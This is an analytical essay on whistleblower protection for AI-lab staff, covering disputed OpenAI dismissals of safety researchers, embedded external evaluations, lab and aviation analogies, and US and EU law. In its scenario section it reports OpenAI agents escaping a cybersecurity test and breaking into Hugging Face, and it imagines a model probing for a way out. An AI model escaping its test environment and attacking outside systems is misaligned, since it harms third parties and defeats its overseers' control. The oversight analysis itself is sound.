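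Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the head of safety called him to a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Forlini.

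Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October to the company's safety oversight bodies, that IT failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. They wrote that she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

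Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Researchers can currently learn a lot about what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The companies fear competition will push them towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

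In the letter, the three also denied leaking information for a September news article about models that were harder to monitor. Balesni in particular had a reason not to, because the article undermined the agreement he was working on. The three mentioned rumours about a memo shared at board level, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised the memo with them.

### What the rules allowed

OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing internal policies "in real time". Both may be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information without having decided what its investigator may tell an outside evaluator whose task is to examine such information. That investigator could break the general rule by doing what he thought was his job.

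OpenAI controlled what METR published in at least one earlier case. METR evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR 2026). But a requirement to approve the finished report does not establish what employees may say to the evaluators during the evaluation.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because they have not seen the messages, the policies in force when the three sent them or the findings of the company's investigation. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI kept other employees who had shared similar material for commercial reasons, which would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. METR presumably has its side of the correspondence with Korbak, but could not publish it if the Hugging Face work was under terms like those in June. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's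 safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to give few details. A full explanation could have revealed the information it was trying to protect, and employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public. However, the lack of detail left the remaining employees to guess. An engineer who does not know what Korbak did wrong can be sure of avoiding it only by not talking to evaluators at all. This chilling effect, in which people keep quiet because they fear punishment, can follow even from a fair dismissal.

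### Evaluators inside the company

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess the company's models from inside. But OpenAI gave them less access than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators in September.

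OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak to assessors from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who is not on the approved list and fears retaliation would therefore have to let the company know that she wanted to talk. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

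Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The restriction protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means Apollo can never publish a claim that rests only on an employee's word.

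Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, under terms that leave a little more room for disagreement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff and ask it to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. But the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

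Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but agreed that they did not meet the promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

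Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have also taken up the dismissals, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue the company's pause on new models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They were in the minority and could not compel him to do either.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

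OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems far more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important techniques. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. He said that the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for sending it, and that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

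The official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a leak. He acknowledged that he had sent a document about safety and security measures for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared documents in this way. According to him, the company objected to a mention of its plans to reach human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he thought was already public.

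OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security. It said it had dealt with an intrusion by a hacker, and told the board about it, before he joined.

His case is easier to assess than those of 2026 because he agrees that he shared a document outside the company. The dispute is over whether that was a serious breach or a pretext. It could have been both, since an employer already annoyed with someone may look harder for a rule he has broken. The Decoder described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so the company may have cared more about his loyalties than his memo.

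Aschenbrenner was warning about the danger that security rules exist to prevent. A company that punishes staff for telling the board about weak security makes it harder for the board to learn of the problem. But a board that wants such warnings must also expect some staff to be careless with secrets themselves. An employee who is right about spies is still not entitled to send confidential plans outside the company.

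### Thomas Butler's missing vials

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The anthrax letters had been sent little more than a year earlier, and about 60 FBI agents came to Lubbock. After lengthy questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and agents arrested him. He later withdrew the statement and said the agents had misled him into signing it.

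*The Trials of Thomas Butler* (Enserink and Malakoff, 2003), published in the journal Science, describes how prosecutors first charged Butler with lying to the FBI and eventually brought 69 counts against him. They accused him of bringing plague samples into the United States illegally, sending some back to Tanzania without the required permit, cheating on his taxes and keeping drug companies' payments that should have gone to the university. They presented him as a man who thought the rules did not apply to him and had caused a national alarm with a false story.

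In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of smuggling plague into the country. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of them about money and three about the shipment to Tanzania. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

The prosecutors had a fair point that a scientist who ships plague without a permit should not escape punishment because he reported something else. But the jury convicted Butler over matters that investigators looked into after his report brought them to Lubbock, not over what he had reported. A researcher who discovers that a vial is missing therefore has to consider what else agents might find, such as an old mislabelled shipment. That year, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney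 general that the case might discourage scientists from working on defences against bioterrorism.

### How much silence does fear cause?

Former OpenAI staff have complained of a chilling effect for years. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that research into the risks of advanced AI was being chilled. Korbak and colleagues describe the same thing in 2026, but all of them had left by the time they spoke, and they had reasons to think badly of the company. Their letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of slowing AI development, so many staff were willing to be critical before the dismissals. But signing with hundreds of others is much safer than reporting a manager alone. A confidential survey, run every few months by an outside body, could show whether staff had become more reluctant to report concerns.

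There is better evidence for other groups. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. Views fell by at least a fifth, even though reading an encyclopaedia is legal and few readers can have thought they were being watched individually. Staff who know that their employer reads its logs have more reason to be careful than those readers did.

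Being watched can also lead people to hide useful knowledge. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could see every production line. Workers had found faster ways to assemble phones but went back to the official method when a manager came near, because explaining took time and might get them into trouble. When Bernstein had curtains hung around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Since these workers hid even improvements from their managers, staff elsewhere might well hide bad news.

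Fear of punishment may still not be the main influence on whether people report danger. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed more than 40,000 of them in 2010 for *Blowing the Whistle: Barriers to Federal Employees Making Disclosures* (2011). About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Yet employees said their decision to report would depend more on whether lives were at risk, and whether the agency would act, than on what would happen to them. People may show more courage in a questionnaire than they would at work. But if the answers are even roughly right, employees will soon stop reporting dangers to a company that ignores their reports, even if it protects whistleblowers.

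Many people fail to report accidents for more ordinary reasons. *Needlestick Injuries among Surgeons in Training* (Makary et al., 2007) surveyed 699 trainees at 17 US medical centres. About half of those who had pricked themselves with a needle had not reported their most recent injury, although it could have given them HIV or hepatitis. The most common reason they gave was lack of time. *A Review and Critique of Academic Lab Safety Research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) reports that 25 to 38 per cent of research laboratory staff surveyed had been in an accident they did not report to their supervisor. Shortening the report form might uncover more of these accidents than promising stronger protection to people who report them.

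In the years after Butler's trial, pathogen laboratories sent the CDC more reports of theft, loss and release. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 727 between 2004 and 2010, with many more in the later years than at the start. If the case frightened scientists into silence, other changes outweighed the effect. The government had made its reporting rules clearer and begun to punish failures to report. Texas A&M University did not report a worker's infection with the bacterium Brucella in 2006, and paid a $1 million penalty after a campaign group exposed the case. Such penalties give a university good reason to report what it knows, but its staff may still hide their own mistakes from it.

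A rise in reports can reflect greater willingness to report rather than more accidents. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight hospital nursing units and was surprised to find that the better-led units recorded more medication errors. Nurses there seemed more willing to admit mistakes than nurses under harsher managers, who hid them. If staff at an AI company raise no concerns, they may likewise be hiding problems.

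### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

#### Written rules for outside contact

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November pilots do this for a few assessors and approved staff. It is too early to know the results, but the terms reported for Apollo already show the main weakness of written rules, that a company can make them clear by making them strict. Better rules would list what staff may always discuss with an approved evaluator, what needs permission, who gives it and how quickly, and what happens when nobody answers. An employee who asked in writing and heard nothing for a week should not lose his job for continuing work his manager had assigned.

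#### Separate offices for leaks and concerns

Aviation separates reporting from punishment. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976. A company could similarly have an ombudsman who receives concerns and whose records the security team cannot open.

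In the FDA case, the government had a separate office for whistleblowers, but the monitoring software captured the scientists' messages to it anyway. In June 2012 that office advised federal agencies not to use monitoring to target such messages. A company that wants to follow this advice has to set its software to ignore messages to the ombudsman and to named regulators.

A thief could send files out by the same route. The company can reduce that risk by limiting the size of each submission, since a worried engineer needs to send only a few pages of text and model weights are far larger. A size limit would not protect a valuable technique that fits in a paragraph, so the recipients would need secure computers and a duty of secrecy.

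#### Independent review before dismissal

A reviewer from outside OpenAI's management could have read Korbak's messages to METR, compared them with the policy in force at the time and checked how the company had treated similar cases. The reviewer could then have told staff, without publishing any secrets, whether the dismissal was justified. An honest employer would benefit from such a review as much as an honest employee, because people outside the company have little reason to take its word.

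To keep a real spy out of the building during the review, the company can suspend the person's access at once and continue to pay them. Military pathogen laboratories already suspend people before investigating them, but the commander or director usually makes the final decision, so the review is not independent. A company could give that decision to a retired judge with a security clearance, or to a board committee with its own lawyers.

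#### No penalty for prompt self-reports

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report dangerous incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported and kept their names confidential. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

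Such promises need limits. The Danish law did not cover gross negligence or sabotage. In the United States, the FAA waives penalties only for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, and not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule at OpenAI would have protected Wang if she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, as she says. The company could still have investigated her claim and punished her if the logs showed she had been reading the messages for weeks.

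Such a rule would have helped Butler less, because it would have covered the missing vials but not the unlicensed shipment or the drug companies' payments. Few people would want an immunity broad enough to cover those. A narrower rule might have helped, requiring investigators looking into a missing sample to refer minor paperwork offences to the laboratory's regulator instead of a prosecutor. Laboratories would then have less reason to hide a loss in the first few hours, when a search is most likely to find the vials or whoever took them.

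## Does the law protect the warnings that matter?

An employer can withdraw the protections its own policies give to whistleblowers. Statutory protections last longer, but they cover only certain people, certain kinds of disclosure and certain recipients. As of December 2026, an American engineer who warns that an AI model is dangerous, but cannot point to a broken law, still has little federal protection.

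### The parts of a whistleblower law

Every such law defines whom it covers, and a worker outside that definition loses her case however good her evidence is. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects people at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the federal bill of that name, reports that narrow readings of Sarbanes-Oxley led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of the dismissed cases, the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

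The law must also define which concerns it covers and who may hear them. Nearly all whistleblower laws protect someone who reports a crime to a regulator. Fewer protect someone who reports a danger, and fewer still protect someone who goes to a journalist.

Legal protection also depends on what each side has to prove. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer three weeks after she reports a concern to a regulator, and blames missed deadlines. If she had to prove that her report was the real reason, she would usually fail, because managers seldom write such reasons down. Under many newer laws, she has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning one reason among others. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

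A fired whistleblower who wins her case usually gets back her old job and lost pay. These remedies suit AI staff poorly. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as a loss. A foreign engineer on a common type of work visa generally has 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor or leave the country, and no court will decide her case that quickly.

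### Danger that breaks no law

US federal employees have long had the right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a rule. In December 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The danger standard can cover a warning about understaffing, even though understaffing is not a crime. The government dismissed her the following year, and she won her job back only in 2011. In her case a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be.

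Private employees have no equivalent national law. Congress has passed separate statutes to protect them in areas such as securities fraud, nuclear power and aviation, but none for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that state laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, with New York an exception. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in 2024.

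A danger standard would not protect every warning. An engineer with test results from a particular model has something specific to report, but Jacob Coxon's fear that competition would one day make Anthropic reckless was probably too general and too distant to qualify.

### Five sets of rules compared

| Rules | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Proof and remedy | Status in December 2026 |
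|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's law on frontier AI | State attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate | Contributing factor; court orders and legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
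| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, or colleagues with power to act | Contributing factor; reinstatement, double back pay and compensation | Introduced in May 2025, not passed |
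| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as the Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Submitted in June 2026, not adopted by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law related to AI, and possibly dangers | Same as the Act | Same as the Act | Discussion draft, not law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act, including ones very likely to happen | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Employer must justify its action; national law sets the remedies | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

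Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). It is the only one of the four American texts that is in force. The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

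Most of a company's staff fall outside the definition of a covered employee. A researcher who trains models and discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The list of bodies to which an employee can safely report also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report serious incidents to that office and members of the public may do so.

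The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers far more people and sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect warnings about weak security, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies. Its main flaw is that a danger counts only if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They may overstate the burden slightly, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the condition is a real problem for the first person to notice a danger, who may have no failure to report because her manager has not yet had a chance to respond.

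Employees may also lose their claims by missing an early deadline. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedure in a 2000 aviation law, which sets a limit of 90 days. An engineer who spent four months looking for a new job before seeing a lawyer could be too late.

The bill has support from both parties and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from 22 whistleblower and AI groups. It has not left the Senate's health and labour committee, so its sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senators Grassley and Coons submitted the amendment on 24 June (Congressional Record, 2026), and Sayidali and colleagues call it nearly identical to the Act. Three weeks later the Senate failed to open debate on the defence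 bill, by 50 votes to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House's bill and on a committee version older than the amendment. The protections could therefore become law through the defence bill only if the negotiators added them separately.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) is harder to interpret. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, with no mention of danger. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" covered by the statute for federal employees, and that statute covers disclosures about danger. A court might decide that this provision also protects AI engineers who report dangers, or that it applies only to government staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office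 of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, mentions only violations of federal AI law.

The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could override three state laws on frontier developers. Staff in California might then lose a narrow protection that clearly covers warnings about danger, and be left with a broad federal one that may not cover them. This change isn't imminent. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft would get through committee, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) said the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

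The EU directive protects the widest range of people and requires the least proof from them. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must show that it had proper grounds for its actions. She may report to the authorities without telling her employer first. She may also go public if the authorities do not act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, not danger as such, so its value to AI staff depends on how much the AI Act forbids.

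### A warning before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Suppose that a month earlier an engineer in San Francisco sees a model under test probing for a way out. Her manager tells her the test will continue, and she reports to the FBI that the model could break into other companies' systems. She probably cannot say that anyone has broken the laws against hacking, because nothing has happened yet and those laws require intent.

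SB 53 probably covers the engineer if she assesses the model's hacking abilities, but probably not if she maintains the servers. She may report to the FBI because it is a federal authority, and the law's list of catastrophic events includes an unsupervised cyberattack. But the break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so even if she had predicted exactly what happened, the harm might have been too small to meet the law's threshold. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the next target could be a hospital network or a power grid.

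She has a second way to report under SB 53, which may be easier. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had promised secure test environments in its framework and wasn't providing them, she could report the breach without showing that anyone might die.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her whatever her job, and a model about to attack outside companies is plausibly a substantial and specific danger. Her manager's refusal to stop the test would strengthen her case, because she could reasonably call it a failure to respond. Her case would be weaker if she had gone to the FBI before telling her manager. The defence-bill amendment would presumably give the same result.

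Under the House draft, an engineer who warned that a model was dangerous would have to rely on the unclear cross-reference for protection, or show that the company was breaching its safety framework. The draft would make such a breach a civil violation of federal law, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If she knew only that the model was dangerous, she could not be sure the draft would protect her.

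In Europe, her case would depend on the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from development, and whistleblower protection extends to breaches that are likely but have not yet happened. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that the law did not apply at all to an unreleased model in a test. Even then, her protection would depend on whether she had reasonable grounds to think the law applied. If she worked in San Francisco, a European court could do little to get her job back.

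She would have less protection if she took her worry to an outside evaluator such as METR. None of SB 53, the Act or the House draft lists evaluators as recipients, so none would clearly have protected the conversations for which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at a testing organisation could not use the Act against the AI company, because the researcher is not its employee or contractor.

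### The routes for pathogen laboratory staff

A US laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must tell the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately and send a detailed form within seven days. It must report the incident even if someone later finds the agent. The same deadlines apply when a release exposes a worker or an agent escapes the main containment equipment.

These duties cover events that have happened, so a technician who thinks next month's experiment is unsafe has nothing to report under them. She can instead call the inspector general of the health or agriculture department, an internal watchdog independent of the department's managers. Both inspectors general accept anonymous reports about safety and security, and the select agent rules require each laboratory to give staff their hotline numbers.

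If a scientist warns that an experiment could start an outbreak, even though the rules allow it, her legal protection depends on who employs her. If she works for the federal government, the law protects her when she reports the danger to an inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. It also protects her if she tells a newspaper, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

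The second scientist works for a contractor in the same building. Gitau and colleagues describe a separate law that protects employees of federal contractors and of organisations with federal grants. It covers warnings about substantial and specific dangers, but the press is not among the recipients it lists.

The third works at a university, where her rights depend on who funds the experiment. If a federal grant pays for it, she has much the same rights as the contractor. If a private foundation pays, she may have to rely on state law or the federal workplace safety law, which covers hazards to workers and gives her 30 days to complain of retaliation.

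In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect whistleblowing contractors from reprisals ordered by federal officials, as the Congressional Record shows. PolicySoup's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would also protect people who refuse illegal orders, and lists it as awaiting further action. The change would matter at places like the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, where contractors work under federal managers.

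The law therefore protects most laboratory staff who report a danger that breaks no law, but it does not protect most AI staff who do the same. Even for laboratory staff, the protection depends on enforcement. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to rule on federal employees' appeals, so a federal scientist who lost her job early in that period could have waited five years for a ruling.

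### What AI companies promise

Company policies can cover dangers that break no law and that whistleblower statutes omit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the official responsible for it, and that complaints about that official could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

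OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and confirms that staff may go to regulators. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the same route to report a breach of the framework. Google relies on a general code of conduct, which bans retaliation against people who report a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law.

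All three are most useful to someone who can name a broken rule. That is easier at a company with a detailed safety framework, because an engineer can say which promise the company has broken. If the framework is too weak, she can report a danger but has no broken rule to cite.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with a director accused in the report. These requirements go beyond what the companies had publicly promised. But each company still judges the complaints made through its own channel, and OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the dispute over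 its 2026 dismissals.

### Whether such laws bring more or better reports

The best evidence comes from finance. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases. It received about 3,000 tips in 2012, more than 18,000 in 2023 and nearly 25,000 in 2024. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, so the number of tips is a poor guide to their value.

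In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, though health care may differ in other ways. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

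Reports also seem to improve conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies facing whistleblower complaints had fewer accounting irregularities for at least two years afterwards. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined over a million reports to companies' internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, though, so the hotlines may not explain all of the difference.

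Protection without rewards has a weaker record. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that employees won only 3.6 per cent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Some of those claims were no doubt bad, but a lawyer who knew the figure would have been unlikely to encourage a client to rely on the law.

Legal protection for whistleblowers does not by itself ensure that anyone acts on their warnings, as a case from nuclear power shows. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer, found that the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was moving more hot fuel into its storage pool during refuelling than its licence allowed. Federal law already protected nuclear whistleblowers, yet he pressed managers and then regulators for years. The regulators, who turned out to have known about the practice, acted decisively only after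 Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. Before the site could restart, they required the owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how it treated staff who raised concerns.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. A warning about an accident that has not happened does not lead to a fine from which a government can pay a reward, or leave accounts that an investigator can check, as fraud does. None of the federal AI proposals includes rewards. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from AI staff, which may provide some direct evidence.

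### Objections from employers and security officials

Employers fear that an underperforming worker who expects to be fired will file a complaint to protect herself. This worry is reasonable, because under the contributing-factor test the company must then meet a high standard of proof to justify dismissing her. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her report. A company that keeps good records can still defend itself, and results under Sarbanes-Oxley suggest that employers seldom lose. A small company with few records would have more reason to worry.

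Another complaint is that outside channels tempt staff to bypass managers who could fix a problem quickly. When the SEC was designing its programme, business groups wanted it to make internal reporting compulsory. The SEC refused, but reported in 2015 that almost 80 per cent of the employees who had won awards had first raised the matter inside their company.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. The federal bills protect only a "lawful act", so an engineer who broke the law to gather her evidence could lose that protection. A 2016 statute gives people immunity for passing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It would not protect the engineer who copied sixty files about a dangerous but legal model, and it certainly would not cover sharing them with a university biologist. She could safely describe the danger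 in her own words, but a regulator might not believe her without the files.

Security officials worry about who else will learn what a whistleblower discloses. In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration, shortly after warning of a possible hijacking plot, decided to take air marshals off some overnight flights to save on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, told a reporter. Members of Congress protested and the agency reversed the decision, but for a short time anyone who read the news could have learned which flights had no guards. The agency later dismissed MacLean, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him because only the agency's regulations, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. The justices accepted that such leaks could endanger the public but left it to Congress or the president to prevent them.

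SB 53 deals with this risk by controlling what officials do with a report. Staff reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing one on. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no such provision. Yet it would let an engineer take evidence to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and few of their offices could safely store the details of a dangerous model.
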